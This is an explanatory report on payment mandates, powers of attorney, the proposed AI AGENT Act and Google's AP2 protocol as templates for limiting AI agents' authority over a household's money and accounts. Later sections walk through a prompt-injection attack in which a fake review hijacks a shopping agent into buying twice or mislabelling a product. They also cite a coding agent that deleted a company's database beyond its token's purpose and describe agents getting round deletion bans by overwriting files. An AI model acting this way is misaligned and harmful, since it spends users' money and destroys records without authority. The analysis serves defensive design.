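UPI Circle lets one person pay from another's account, which makes it the closest match among bank mandates to an AI agent's permissions. The account holder, or primary user, links a secondary user, such as a parent without a bank account or an employee who buys supplies. People were already paying for others informally. NDTV quotes an NPCI statement that about 6 percent of UPI users make many payments, mainly for this reason.

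NPCI's *RBI Governor Launches Key Digital Payment Initiatives at Global Fintech Festival 2024* (2024) describes two forms of delegation. With full delegation, the secondary user starts and completes payments alone, up to ₹5,000 (about $53) each and ₹15,000 a month. With partial delegation, the secondary user starts a payment and the primary user completes it with a PIN. These payments can be much larger because the usual UPI limits apply.

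The monthly limit makes splitting a purchase less useful, because three payments of ₹5,000 use it up. A primary user can have up to five secondary users, who together could spend at most ₹75,000 a month (about $790) under full delegation. The primary user can set a lower monthly limit, watch every payment and revoke access at any time, according to NPCI's *UPI Circle FAQs*. Google's *Empower your family and friends with UPI payments using UPI Circle* shows that this takes a few taps in the company's payment app.

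Under partial delegation, a secondary user can't set up automatic payments. This rule is valuable for AI agents because it stops one approved payment from becoming a standing permission that outlasts the agent's access. Without it, an agent could sign the couple up for a monthly service in June, and the service would keep charging them after they disconnected the agent in July.

A secondary user with full delegation can spend only ₹5,000 in the first 24 hours, according to NDTV. This limits the damage if a fraudster has tricked somebody into linking a stranger to their account. But the limit then rises even if the primary user hasn't checked any payments. An agent would better earn the couple's trust if its limit rose only after they had checked its first few payments.

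The main limits on full delegation have not changed since 2024. BHIM, NPCI's own payment app, added full delegation in November 2025 with the same monthly maximum of ₹15,000, according to Outlook Money's *BHIM rolls out delegated UPI payments with spending caps and long validity*. The payment company PhonePe also still lists that maximum.

The table applies the six questions for judging a template to three of these mandates.

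| Question | Direct Debit | Indian e-mandate | UPI Circle, full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it limit? | Who may collect | Payee and amount | Amount |
| Who enforces it? | The bank | The bank or card issuer | The bank and the UPI system |
| Does it cap the total? | No | No, only each payment | Yes, each month |
| Does it expire? | Not while collections continue | At the end of its validity period | When the mandate ends or the primary user revokes it |
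| Who can raise it? | The company, with notice | The customer, with a step-up check | The primary user, up to NPCI's maximum |
| Who bears the loss? | The bank refunds errors | RBI's limits on customer liability apply to unauthorised payments | Unsettled for AI agents |

### Extending UPI Circle to AI agents

UPI Circle had begun to include machines by late 2025. Paytm's *All UPI Circle Transaction Limits* describes linked devices and software that start payments within the primary user's limits. Paytm expects smart TVs, cars and speakers to use the feature, but it works only on products that have added it.

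NPCI then developed a protocol for AI agents. Agents would be able to make small payments without approval for each one, according to a Reuters report carried by Deccan Chronicle on 1 September 2026 (*India Preparing Framework to Let AI Agents Make Small UPI Payments*, 2026). *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) adds that the protocol would build on UPI Circle, with the agent as a secondary user. It would also use Reserve Pay, which sets aside money in the customer's account for several later debits. Banks currently limit the reserved amount to about $105 for up to 90 days, though both limits could change for agents.

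Such a reserve would suit an untested agent. If the couple set aside $100 for groceries, the agent couldn't spend more than that through the reserve, however many orders it placed, and its permission would end within three months.

NPCI planned to launch the protocol in Mumbai on 10 September, but late the evening before, it told the industry that the protocol was on hold. RBI still had to approve it. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) cites five people who knew of the decision, and reports that the open questions include user protection and liability when an agent goes rogue. NPCI expected to need a few more months before seeking approval again. Payment companies elsewhere have gone ahead with their own systems, such as Google's AP2.

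In November RBI proposed stronger controls for all digital payments. Business Standard's *RBI proposes greater customer control over digital payments to curb fraud* (2026) reports that the draft would let customers set limits for each payment, payee and day, and block a payment channel during chosen hours. The draft also includes a check by a trusted person on high-value transfers, which would bring something like dual approval to personal accounts. RBI dropped an earlier idea of delaying some large transfers by an hour. Comments are open until 14 December.

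The draft's "stop switch" would immediately block new payments from an account, but existing recurring mandates would continue. The April framework likewise exempts recurring payments from any other limits the customer has set. Both rules are reasonable, because a customer who lowers a daily limit probably doesn't want to lose their life insurance. But a couple who pressed the switch because their agent was misbehaving would not stop any recurring payments the agent had helped them set up. They would need a list of those mandates and a way to end each one.

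### Automatic payment and attention

All these mandates depend on the customer to notice a problem and refuse, complain or cancel. Two large studies suggest that people are less attentive once payments are automatic.

Sexton's *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (2015) found that enrolling in automatic bill payment increased electricity use by 4.0 percent for households and by up to 8.1 percent for businesses. Sexton compared the change in customers' electricity use after they enrolled with the change among customers who did not enroll. The data came from Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, and covered 1994 to 2010. They included more than 14 million monthly records for homes and 3 million for businesses, according to Duke University's *Consumption Rises With Automated Bill Payment* (2015).

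This method removes the effects of lasting differences between the two groups, such as home size, and of events that affected everyone, such as a hot summer. It can't fully exclude changes that coincided with enrollment. A couple might choose automatic payment just after having a baby and use more electricity because of the baby. Sexton's explanation is that people who no longer look at their bills behave as if electricity were cheaper. This is an inference, because the records measure consumption and not attention, but another result supports it. Low-income customers on a plan that spread seasonal peaks over the year used 6.7 percent more electricity.

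On a monthly bill of $150, a 4 percent increase is about $6. No bank would flag it, since the company charged the right price for electricity that the household used. Sexton suggests asking customers to confirm each bill with one click. That would give them a monthly check, but people who approve nearly every prompt from a coding agent may also learn to confirm bills without looking at the amount.

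Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, studied what happens to subscriptions when a bank replaces an expired, lost or stolen card. Subscribers usually have to enter the new card details to keep a subscription, so doing nothing, which used to renew it, now cancels it. The study used records from a large US card network for ten subscription services, including entertainment, security and newspapers. The final sample had about 635,000 pairings of an account with a service, all with a card replacement 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

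The services lost an average of 8 percent of their original subscribers per month in the two months around a card replacement, compared with 2 percent in other months. Grocery spending returned fully to its earlier level, so customers had not abandoned the card.

Einav and colleagues then used two models to estimate how much the services earned from people who would otherwise have cancelled. In the inattention model, subscribers consider cancelling in only about one month in five or six on average. This inattention raised the services' revenue by an average of 87 percent, with a range from 14 to 230 percent. In the other model, subscribers always pay attention but find cancelling a nuisance, and revenue rose by an average of 120 percent.

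The data can't separate the two causes, although Einav and colleagues think inattention matters more. An AI agent could help with the nuisance by cancelling on request, but the couple won't ask if they have forgotten the subscription.

A compulsory decision every six months would cut the extra revenue by 45 percent in the inattention model and 48 percent in the other model. This somewhat supports the six-month expiry in the couple's budget, but the figures come from a simulation that assumes the same people subscribe at the same prices. Einav and colleagues cite a newspaper experiment in which fewer people signed up when renewal was automatic, so some customers foresee their own inertia.

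India has since removed some of these accidental reminders. The 2026 framework lets banks transfer existing mandates to a reissued card, which prevents missed payments but also means customers are no longer prompted to reconsider the mandates. A mandate that carries over automatically needs an expiry date to prompt that review.

### A month of household bills

Suppose the couple's bank offered both forms of delegation together, and they named the agent as a secondary user for six months. The agent may pay four companies up to $120 at a time and $300 in any 30 days, after a day's notice. One partner must enter a PIN for anything above those limits, and both must approve a new payee. Payments they approve still count toward the $300.

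| Date | Bill | What the bank does | 30-day total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October | Electricity, $104 | Pays | $104 |
| 6 October | Water, $48 | Pays | $152 |
| 11 October | Internet, $90, up from $45 after an introductory offer | Pays | $242 |
| 15 October | Streaming, $18, which nobody has watched since July | Pays | $260 |
| 22 October | Water, $55 extra after a meter reading | Asks for a PIN, which one partner enters | $315 |
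| 27 October | $400 invoice in the roofer's name, with a new account number | Asks both partners, who phone the roofer and refuse | $315 |

The mandate worked well against the forged invoice because the bank treated the new account as a new payee, whatever name was on the invoice, and the agent couldn't approve the payment itself. Even if the account had belonged to an approved payee, the $400 payment would have exceeded the limit. The bank could not tell that the invoice was forged, so the couple still had to phone the roofer.

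The bank also pays $45 for the internet increase and $18 for streaming, which the couple would probably not have chosen to spend. That $63 is nearly a quarter of the $260 that went out without a PIN, and would come to $378 over six months. The bank has no reason to refuse, because every payment went to an approved company for an amount within the limits. A refund for errors wouldn't help either, because both companies charged what they were owed.

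The $300 limit triggers a check on the wrong bill. On 1 November the electricity company asks for another $104. October's electricity payment no longer counts, so the total stands at $211. The new bill would take it to $315, so the bank asks for a PIN. The partner who answers sees an ordinary electricity bill and approves it, although the main change since September is the price of the internet connection.

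A rule based on changes would catch that sooner. The bank could ask for a PIN whenever a company charges at least 20 percent more than its last bill, which would have stopped the internet payment on 11 October. Electricity bills vary with the seasons, so the bank should compare each one with the bill for the same month a year earlier.

No rule about amounts would flag the streaming service, because it charges the same $18 every month. The couple will have to decide whether to keep it when the mandate expires, provided the renewal screen lists each payee separately and has no button to renew them all. The agent could ask about the subscription earlier if it knew that nobody was watching, but the couple would first have to give it access to their viewing history.

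## Powers of attorney and the powers that must be named

A bank mandate covers only payments. If the couple also want their agent to deal with the insurer, cancel subscriptions and sort out their taxes, they need to give it broader authority. People have long granted such authority through a power of attorney, a document in which a principal authorises somebody to act in their place, sometimes in nearly all their affairs. If an elderly mother signs one that names her daughter as agent, the daughter can deal with her mother's bank, landlord and pension fund, and what she signs binds her mother as if her mother had signed it.

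### General, limited, durable and springing powers

A general power of attorney covers most of the principal's property and business. A limited power covers one matter, such as signing the papers for a house sale. Either can be durable, meaning it stays in force if the principal becomes incapacitated. Either can also be springing, meaning it takes effect only on a future date or event, typically the principal's incapacity.

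NCCUSL's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006) sets detailed rules for all of these. NCCUSL, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, drafts model laws that apply only in US states that enact them. Under the Act, a power of attorney is durable and takes effect immediately unless the document says otherwise. An earlier model law made durability the exception. The drafters reversed that default because they assumed most people want to avoid having a court appoint a guardian.

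A springing power gives the daughter no authority while her mother can still manage, which makes it look safer, but somebody has to certify that the mother has become incapacitated. The mother can choose who does this, and may choose the daughter. If she chooses nobody, a doctor or psychologist decides. The drafters reason that anyone trustworthy enough to hold the power later should be trustworthy enough to hold it now. In a survey of lawyers that informed the Act, 61 percent said their clients preferred immediate powers and 23 percent said springing ones.

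The couple could give their agent a springing power to rebook a flight if the airline cancels it. Software outside the agent should confirm the cancellation with the airline, because otherwise the agent would decide when its own authority takes effect.

### General authority by subject

The Act divides general authority into 13 subjects, including real estate, banking, insurance, taxes, lawsuits and retirement plans. On the Act's standard form, the principal initials each subject she wants to delegate, and the Act's full definition of that subject then applies. Initialling "Banks and Other Financial Institutions", for example, allows the agent to open and close accounts, withdraw money, empty a safe deposit box, and borrow money with the principal's belongings as security. A mother who wants her daughter to pay the rent may not expect to give her the power to borrow. To exclude it, she has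 to read the definition and strike out that part.

Every subject also comes with supporting powers, such as making contracts, settling claims and reading the principal's mail. If two subjects overlap, the broader authority applies. That helps a bank clerk deciding whether the daughter may act, but it would be a poor rule for an AI agent, whose permissions accumulate from many separate approvals. Claude Code's rule is safer because a ban on an action applies in every permission mode.

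### The powers in section 201

Some powers are so risky that general words never include them. Even a document that lets the agent do everything the principal could do does not give the agent any of the following powers, which section 201 requires the document to grant expressly:

- creating, changing or ending a trust during the principal's lifetime;
- making a gift;
- creating or changing rights of survivorship, which decide who takes over jointly owned property when one owner dies;
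- creating or changing a beneficiary, such as the person who receives a life insurance payout;
- delegating the agent's authority to somebody else;
- giving up the principal's right to a survivor's pension or annuity;
- using powers that the principal holds on behalf of others, for example as a trustee;
- refusing property that the principal is due to receive, which states may leave off the list.

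The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) follows this list closely but adds that a court order can also grant the authority.

Section 201 sorts actions by kind, regardless of size. With general authority over real estate, the daughter may sell her mother's $400,000 house, but she needs an express grant to give a grandson $100 of her mother's money for his birthday. Unlike a gift, a sale should bring in money of equal value. Changing the beneficiary of a life insurance policy costs nothing at the time but can redirect the entire payout years later, so no spending limit would prevent it.

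But the list has gaps. If the daughter sells the house to a friend at half its value, she has in effect made a $200,000 gift under her power to sell. Only her general duties to her mother prohibit that.

An express grant comes with restrictions. The Act caps gifts to each recipient unless the document sets another limit. An agent who isn't the principal's spouse, ancestor or descendant can't use the power to benefit themselves or their dependants unless the document allows it. On the standard form, a warning precedes the list of powers, and the principal must initial each one they grant.

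### The agent's duties and records

An agent under a power of attorney is a fiduciary, someone the law requires to act for another person's benefit. Whatever the document says, the agent must act in good faith, stay within the authority granted, and follow the principal's reasonable expectations as far as the agent knows them, and otherwise act in the principal's best interest. Other duties apply unless the document changes them. They include loyalty, avoiding conflicts of interest, taking ordinary care, and recording every receipt, payment and transaction.

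Nobody has to inspect those records. The daughter must produce them only if her mother, a guardian, a court or a protective agency asks, or if the estate's representative asks after her mother's death. She then has 30 days, or 60 if she explains the delay. The drafters limited who can ask in order to protect the principal's financial privacy, but a mother with advanced dementia is unlikely to ask for the records.

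The Act compensates by letting many more people ask a court to review the agent's conduct, including relatives, heirs, caregivers and anyone else with a sufficient interest in the principal's welfare. If the mother objects, the court must dismiss the case unless it finds that she is no longer capable of revoking the power. NCCUSL comments that court review may often be the only way to detect and stop the abuse of an incapacitated principal.

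An agent who breaks these rules must restore the principal's property to its previous value and repay any legal fees taken from it. The mother can excuse careless mistakes in advance, but not dishonesty or reckless indifference to her interests.

### Relying on the document, and ending it

A power of attorney is useless if banks refuse to accept it. In the same survey of lawyers, 63 percent reported occasional difficulty getting others to accept one, and 17 percent frequent difficulty. The Act therefore protects anyone who accepts a notarised power in good faith. A bank that doesn't know the daughter has exceeded her authority can treat her as having acted properly and has no duty to investigate. In the stricter of two versions offered to states, a bank that refuses any notarised power without a valid reason may have to pay the legal costs of the case that forces it to accept. It may refuse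 if it reports a good-faith suspicion of abuse to the authorities.

This arrangement leaves the principal with much of the risk. Suppose the mother revokes the power and tells the bank's head office, but nobody tells her branch. A clerk there can still pay the daughter, because under the Act only the knowledge of the employee handling the transaction counts. A bank dealing with an AI agent could avoid that problem by checking a live record of the mandate before each payment.

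A power ends when the principal dies or revokes it, when its purpose is complete, or on any end date in the document. Unless the document says otherwise, a spouse's authority also ends when either partner files for divorce. A power with no end date does not expire with age, so one signed in 2006 can still be valid in 2026. *Is your LPA gathering dust?* (Stanyer, 2026) advises people in England and Wales to review theirs at least every five years and after any major life event.

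Signing a new power of attorney doesn't cancel an old one unless the new document says so. Similarly, the couple could switch to a different AI agent and mistakenly leave the first one connected to their email.

### Lasting powers of attorney in England and Wales

The equivalent in England and Wales is the lasting power of attorney (LPA). The principal is called the donor and the agent the attorney. There are separate forms for property and finance and for health and welfare, so a donor can trust her daughter with her bank account but not with medical decisions. According to WSP Solicitors (2025), people made about 808,000 applications for property LPAs and 688,000 for health LPAs in 2024. A health attorney can act only once the donor lacks the capacity to decide, but a property attorney can start earlier if the donor agrees.

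An attorney can't use an LPA until the Office of the Public Guardian (OPG), a government agency, has registered it. The agency's *OPG annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the average wait as 45 working days. Registration lets the OPG find defects in the document, but it doesn't test the attorney's honesty. It also creates a central record, which a bank can consult online with a code from the donor or attorney.

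Donors often appoint more than one attorney. Attorneys appointed "jointly" must all agree. Attorneys appointed "jointly and severally" can each act alone, as co-agents can by default under the American Act. NCCUSL discourages naming several agents, because the principal has more people to monitor and the agents may take conflicting actions.

In one English case, Counsel's *Re MC*, a mother had appointed her daughter and son as her attorneys, jointly and severally. The Court of Protection, which handles the affairs of people who lack capacity, found that the daughter had exceeded her authority but that it had no grounds to remove the son. In another, Counsel's *Re EL*, the court revoked the LPA partly because the two attorneys were so hostile to each other that the arrangement no longer worked properly. If the couple use several AI agents, separate mandates would let them remove one without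 disrupting the others.

### What the abuse figures show

The Public Guardian investigates concerns about attorneys and about deputies, whom the court appoints for people without an LPA. The table gives the figures for the year to March 2026.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Powers of attorney on the register | 10,620,245 |
| Concerns raised | 13,183 |
| Concerns accepted for investigation | 3,645 |
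| Investigations closed | 2,982 |
| Closed investigations that led to court action (13 percent) | about 390 |

That is about one court case for every 27,000 registered powers, but it isn't a rate of abuse. Many donors register an LPA years before anyone needs to use it, and many have two. A case also reaches court only if somebody notices a problem and reports it. A donor with dementia often can't, and the attorney may be the only person who sees the bank statements.

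The agency's oversight also ends when the donor dies. CASCAIDr's *Oldham MBC criticised for failure to inform a relative about safeguarding concerns* (2026) describes an investigation that stopped for this reason. The agency told a relative that it had found no evidence to support the concerns before the death, so this was probably not undetected abuse. But an investigation with strong evidence would also have stopped when the donor died.

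Another 82 percent of closed investigations needed no further action. This group includes both cases without evidence of wrongdoing and cases where the investigation itself resolved the problem, so it doesn't show how many complaints were unfounded. Investigations took 198 working days on average, more than nine months, against a target of 70. An attorney can keep using the power during that time unless the court suspends them.

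Counts of court action don't show how many attorneys lost their powers. The agency filed 431 applications about attorneys and deputies, down from 509 the year before, partly because of a decision to file a few test cases first when many cases involve the same person. Another 33 cases no longer needed an application, sometimes because the attorney had stepped down. The Transparency Project's *Is the Court of Protection really facing rocketing financial abuse by attorneys* cites a count of 68 attorneys and deputies removed for financial abuse or theft in 2013. That count would also omit anyone who resigned before the court ruled.

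An application doesn't prove abuse either. In *The Public Guardian and applications to revoke lasting powers of attorney*, Cooper describes representing two attorneys whom the Public Guardian tried and failed to remove. The court ordered the Public Guardian to pay half their legal costs. To estimate how common abuse is, researchers would have to sample LPAs in use, including those nobody had complained about, and check the accounts.

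Individual cases show more about how abuse happens. Kingsley Napley's *Update on cases from the Court of Protection* describes a gardener who became his client's attorney and used her money to run a car in his wife's name. In a case from the agency's annual report, attorneys failed to provide accounts, so investigators obtained the records from financial institutions. They found that the donor was in debt and that the attorneys had probably misused her money. An investigation of an AI agent should likewise use records from the bank or email provider, because the agent's own log could be wrong or incomplete.

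### The widest authority with the least supervision

A durable power is most useful when the principal can no longer manage her affairs, which is also when she can no longer supervise her agent. On the day she signs, the mother can read her bank statements, question a payment and revoke the power. Ten years later, with advanced dementia, she can do none of this, but her daughter's legal authority is unchanged. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the daughter then has nearly all the real authority.

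Denzil Lush, a retired senior judge of the Court of Protection, said that he would not sign a lasting power of attorney himself because the safeguards were too weak. According to Kingsley Napley's *Powers of attorney too risky*, he considered a professional deputy safer. Deputies must report to the Public Guardian every year on their decisions and the person's finances, whereas attorneys file no routine report. But staff have to review the annual reports, and the protected person pays a fee for the supervision. There are about 64,000 deputyships and more than 10 million registered powers of attorney, so supervising every attorney this way would require a far larger agency.

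The couple can still make their own decisions, but some weeks they won't be able to supervise an AI agent, for example because one of them is in hospital. Their mandate could shrink automatically in such periods. If neither partner has reviewed the agent's activity for 45 days, the agent could lose all its powers except paying regular bills to approved companies until one of them reviews it. It should keep that power because unpaid bills are one of the problems that durable powers of attorney exist to prevent.

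### A named list for an AI agent

An AI agent's mandate could use the same structure. The couple would grant ordinary powers by subject, such as email, calendar and household bills. A separate list would contain powers that no general permission includes, even one labelled "full access". The mandate below is one possibility, using the payment limits the couple set at the bank.

| Power | Closest rule for a human agent | The couple's mandate |
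|---|---|---|
| Read email, draft replies, manage the calendar | General authority by subject | Included with the subject |
| Pay approved companies | General authority over banking | Up to $120 at a time and $300 in any 30 days |
| Delete records | Duty to keep records | Named: only duplicate files, which remain recoverable for 30 days |
| Pay a new payee | Gifts need an express grant, but ordinary payments don't | Named: both partners approve each new payee |
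| Pass on authority | Delegation needs an express grant | Named: one booking agent, calendar only, for one day |
| Change its own permissions | The agent must stay within the authority granted | May give up powers but never add them |

The list is stricter about payments than section 201, because a human agent with banking powers can pay any genuine bill. A daughter who receives an invoice from an unknown roofer can look at the roof, but the AI agent has only the invoice, which may be forged.

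The couple should also name some actions that, like changing a beneficiary, cost nothing at the time. An agent could add a rule that forwards all their email to an outside address, or change the phone number the bank uses to confirm their identity. Either change could give a stranger control of their accounts without triggering a spending limit.

If Railway had allowed deletion only with tokens that expressly listed that power, the coding agent could not have deleted PocketOS's database with a token for managing web domains.

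The list fails if the agent can get the same result with an ordinary power, as the daughter could by selling the house cheaply. An agent that can't delete a file may still be able to overwrite it with a blank page. Similarly, auto mode in Claude Code doesn't review most of the agent's edits to project files. The mandate should ban the agent from causing the loss of a record by any means, and the storage service should enforce this by keeping old versions that the agent can't remove.

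It also fails if people accept the whole list on the first day. Phone users learned to ignore permission pages, and they could learn to ignore the warning on the power of attorney form too if it appeared during every app's set-up. The couple would do better to grant a named power only when a task first needs it, with an end date. They might grant the power to delete for one afternoon to clear out duplicate photos.

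### What software can't owe

NCCUSL describes the Act as an exchange in which banks must generally accept an agent's authority without investigating, and the principal is protected by the list of named powers, the agent's duties and liability, and court review. The list of named powers is easy to build into software, but the duties and liability depend on an agent who has money to lose and can understand that betraying a parent is wrong.

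An AI agent has no savings to repay a loss and no reputation it would fear losing. The Act defines an agent as a "person", which covers individuals, companies and other legal entities, so software doesn't qualify. A company that runs an AI agent could hold the power and owe the duties itself, but it may state in its terms of service that it only supplies a tool.

If the daughter uses an AI agent to manage her mother's bills, she probably remains responsible for its mistakes. The Act protects an agent who delegates to another person after choosing and monitoring that person with care, but it has no such rule for delegating to software.

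Some duties are easier for software to meet. An AI agent can log every transaction, and it has no inheritance to protect. But its provider may have interests of its own. If a shop pays the provider a commission, the agent could favor that shop in thousands of small purchases, each within the couple's limits. A provider's mistake can also affect every customer at once, whereas a daughter who abuses her power of attorney harms only her mother. The Public Guardian already needs special procedures for attorneys who act for many people, and a popular AI agent could act for millions.

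### The AI AGENT Act

A US Senate bill, S. 5051, would create legal duties for some AI agents. Senator Mark Warner (2026) argues that an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". Warner published a discussion draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July. The bill would also require the largest online platforms to give outside agents access, so that people don't have to use a platform's own agent.

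Senator Mark Warner's draft *AI AGENT Act of 2026* calls the software it covers a "custodial user agent". An agent qualifies only if a user has expressly authorised it to deal with a large platform on the user's behalf, and the authorisation must be transparent, documented, limited in scope and revocable. A platform counts as large if it had more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year.

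Many of the duties in the draft resemble those of a human agent under a power of attorney. A custodial user agent:

- must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations;
- must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person;
- must keep real-time records and show them to the user on request;
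- must not use the user's data for advertising or profiling;
- must not pass its authority to an agent run by another company, unless the user has specifically agreed and the second agent has the same duties.

Users couldn't waive these duties, even by accepting terms of service. That is stricter than the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which lets a principal change the duty of loyalty. A mother may want her daughter to invest in the family business, but few people would knowingly let a technology company's agent work against them. The ban on delegating authority also resembles section 201 of the Act, though the ban appears to let a provider divide a task among its own agents without asking the user.

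The draft doesn't include a longer list of named powers. It would give people the right to let an agent manage their purchases, posts and account settings on the same terms that apply to them. An agent with all that authority could delete years of posts or change the settings that protect the account. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could set narrower terms for particular kinds of business, but the draft doesn't require it to.

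Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them for violations and seek fines, counting each affected user as a separate violation. But the draft places the duties on the software and requires the provider only to take reasonable measures to ensure compliance. A provider would be responsible for an agent's violations if they formed "a pattern or practice", and a single misread invoice might not qualify.

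Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, finds similar duties in the bill that Warner introduced, but notes that the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses between the user, seller, platform and provider when an agent acts without authorisation. The firm gives the example of a request to "book a good hotel in New York" that leads to a far more expensive booking than the user expected. The bill also doesn't cover an agent that controls the user's browser and appears to the platform as the user, so such an agent could bypass the separate entrance where platforms would check its registration.

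Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* pointed out that the technical prerequisites were not yet in place when the draft appeared. The draft would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology 180 days to identify or develop standards for revocable delegation and auditable records.

The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) records the bill's referral to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on the day Warner introduced it, and the bill remains pending there. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse, and a senator would have to introduce it again.

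## Payment mandates for AI agents in AP2 and ChatGPT Wallet

The AI AGENT Act would require delegation standards, and companies have already started writing their own for payments. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, turns a user's instructions into signed mandates that shops and payment companies can check before any money moves. Google has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, where two working groups are turning it into a standard. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, is more cautious and asks the user to approve every purchase.

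### Checkout and payment mandates

The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, uses two mandates for each purchase. The checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent presents it to the shop. The payment mandate covers what the agent may pay, and the agent presents it to the companies that handle the payment.

Either mandate can be open or closed. An open mandate contains conditions that the user signs in advance, such as a maximum price. A closed mandate authorises one final purchase, with a particular cart, price and card. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandates directly. If they will be away, they sign open mandates, and the agent later signs the closed ones. The shop and the payment companies then receive both the open and closed mandates and check that the purchase meets the conditions.

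The specification divides the work into five roles:

- the shopping agent finds products, fills the cart and completes the purchase;
- the merchant sets the price, signs the cart and checks the checkout mandate;
- the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate before it releases a payment token;
- the merchant's payment processor checks that the token fits this purchase and takes the payment;
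- the "trusted surface" is the approval screen, where the user reads the mandates and consents.

One company can fill several or all of these roles. Only the approval screen must work entirely without a language model. A shop may use a model to negotiate with the agent, but it has to check mandates with ordinary, predictable code. The reason, according to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, is that prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model, is infeasible to prevent, so AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker.

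### Buying shoes while the user is away

The documentation's running example is a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers that cost $199. Its sample mandate allows up to $200 and expires after an hour. Suppose instead that one partner in the couple wants the shoes for at most $210, from either of two shops, by Friday. They are sold out, and she doesn't want to keep checking. The purchase would go as follows:

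1. She tells the agent what she wants. It drafts an open checkout mandate (one pair, gold, size 9, either shop) and an open payment mandate (at most $210, her credit card, either shop).
2. The approval screen shows her both drafts. She consents with a fingerprint, and the screen signs them. The signed mandates name the agent's public key, so only an agent with the matching private key can use them. The payment mandate also contains a code computed from the checkout mandate, which ties the two together.
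3. On Thursday night the first shop has the shoes for $199. The agent puts them in a cart, and the shop signs the cart to show that it will fulfil the order.
4. The agent uses its own key to sign closed mandates for that cart.
5. The credential provider compares the amount, shop and card with her conditions and releases a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the shop, which checks that the cart hasn't changed and contains what she asked for.
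7. The shop's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this cart and takes $199.
8. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

If the shop can't tell whether the purchase meets her conditions, it can send back an error and ask her to approve the final cart herself. The shop must also receive a valid checkout mandate before completing the sale, so a shop using AP2 would have refused the shirt order that a user had told an agent not to place.

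Separating the mandates limits what each company learns. The shop doesn't need to see the payment mandate, so it can't find out that she would pay $210 and charge her that much. The agent also has to withhold conditions that don't matter for this purchase, such as the name of the other shop. A shop that processes its own payments could see her maximum, but only after it had signed a price. With a mandate for repeat purchases, it could use that knowledge the next time.

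### What a mandate can limit

The documentation defines ten constraints for open mandates.

| Mandate | Constraint | What the purchase must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout | Allowed merchants | The shop is on the list |
| Checkout | Line items | The cart holds the required items in the required quantities, and nothing else |
| Payment | Amount range | The payment lies between a minimum and a maximum |
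| Payment | Budget | This payment and all earlier ones under the mandate stay within a total |
| Payment | Agent recurrence | Payments are far enough apart (from a day to a year, or on demand) and don't exceed any maximum number |
| Payment | Allowed payees | The recipient is on the list |
| Payment | Allowed payment instruments | The card or account is on the list |
| Payment | Allowed payment initiation providers | Any company that starts the payment for the user is on the list |
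| Payment | Reference | The payment belongs to the checkout mandate signed with it |
| Payment | Execution date | The payment happens within a set period |

The item check is strict. If the agent adds a $9 bottle of shoe cleaner, the shop has to reject the cart, even though the $208 total is below the $210 maximum.

The budget is cumulative, but it covers the whole life of the mandate and never restarts, so the couple's household limit of $300 in any 30 days has no direct equivalent. They could come close by signing a new mandate each month, with a $300 budget and a 30-day expiry, though this has the same weakness as any limit that restarts.

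AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that gives the agent enough time for its task, but doesn't require an expiry date. An open mandate with a recurrence rule and no end date would be a standing permission, like a Direct Debit with a maximum amount.

The draft is also inconsistent about units. It defines the amount range in cents, and the shoe example correctly gives $200 as 20000. But the example beside that definition has a maximum of 100.50, which makes sense only in dollars. The budget definition gives no unit. A payment company that read 20000 as dollars would allow payments up to a hundred times the intended limit, so the working groups need to settle this before anyone relies on the limits.

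### Limits that depend on the agent

Suppose hidden instructions in a fake product review hijack the agent on Thursday night. The agent can't spend more than $210 in one payment or send money to a shop that isn't on the list. But it can try to buy the shoes twice, for $199 at the first shop and $205 at the second, a total of $404. Each shop receives a valid mandate and can't know about the other order.

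The specification forbids an agent from using an open mandate again until it has a receipt showing that the previous attempt failed. However, that rule relies on the agent, which the designers otherwise refuse to trust. Credential providers, card networks and payment processors are allowed but not required to reject overlapping purchases. AP2 suggests that the agent's provider protect the receipts from the model and keep the signing key behind ordinary code that inspects each closed mandate before signing it. That would be a real limit, but a shop can't tell from a mandate whether the provider built its agent this way.

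The rules for repeat purchases are stronger, because a payment company that checks a budget has to add up what the agent has already spent. The partner would therefore be safer if her mandate included a $210 budget and a maximum of one payment, even though she wants only one pair. It should also name a single card, because that card's provider can see both orders, while each shop's payment processor may see only one.

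| Rule | Who applies it |
|---|---|
| Item and shop | The shop |
| Amount, payee and card | The payment companies |
| Total across repeat payments | A payment company that sees all of them |
| Single use of an open mandate | The agent; payment companies may help |
| Choice among the permitted products and shops | The agent |
| Passing a mandate to a second agent | Nobody yet, because version 0.2 leaves this out |

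The approval screen shows the mandate accurately, but the agent wrote the mandate, so the partner has to notice any mistake, such as size 6 instead of size 9. A hijacked agent could also mislead her about the product. She reads the product's title but the shop matches its ID number, and the agent supplies both. Unless the screen looks up the ID in the shop's catalogue, the agent could attach the title "SuperShoe Limited Edition Gold" to another product's ID. A user who is present at checkout is better protected, because the closed mandate refers to a cart that the shop has signed.

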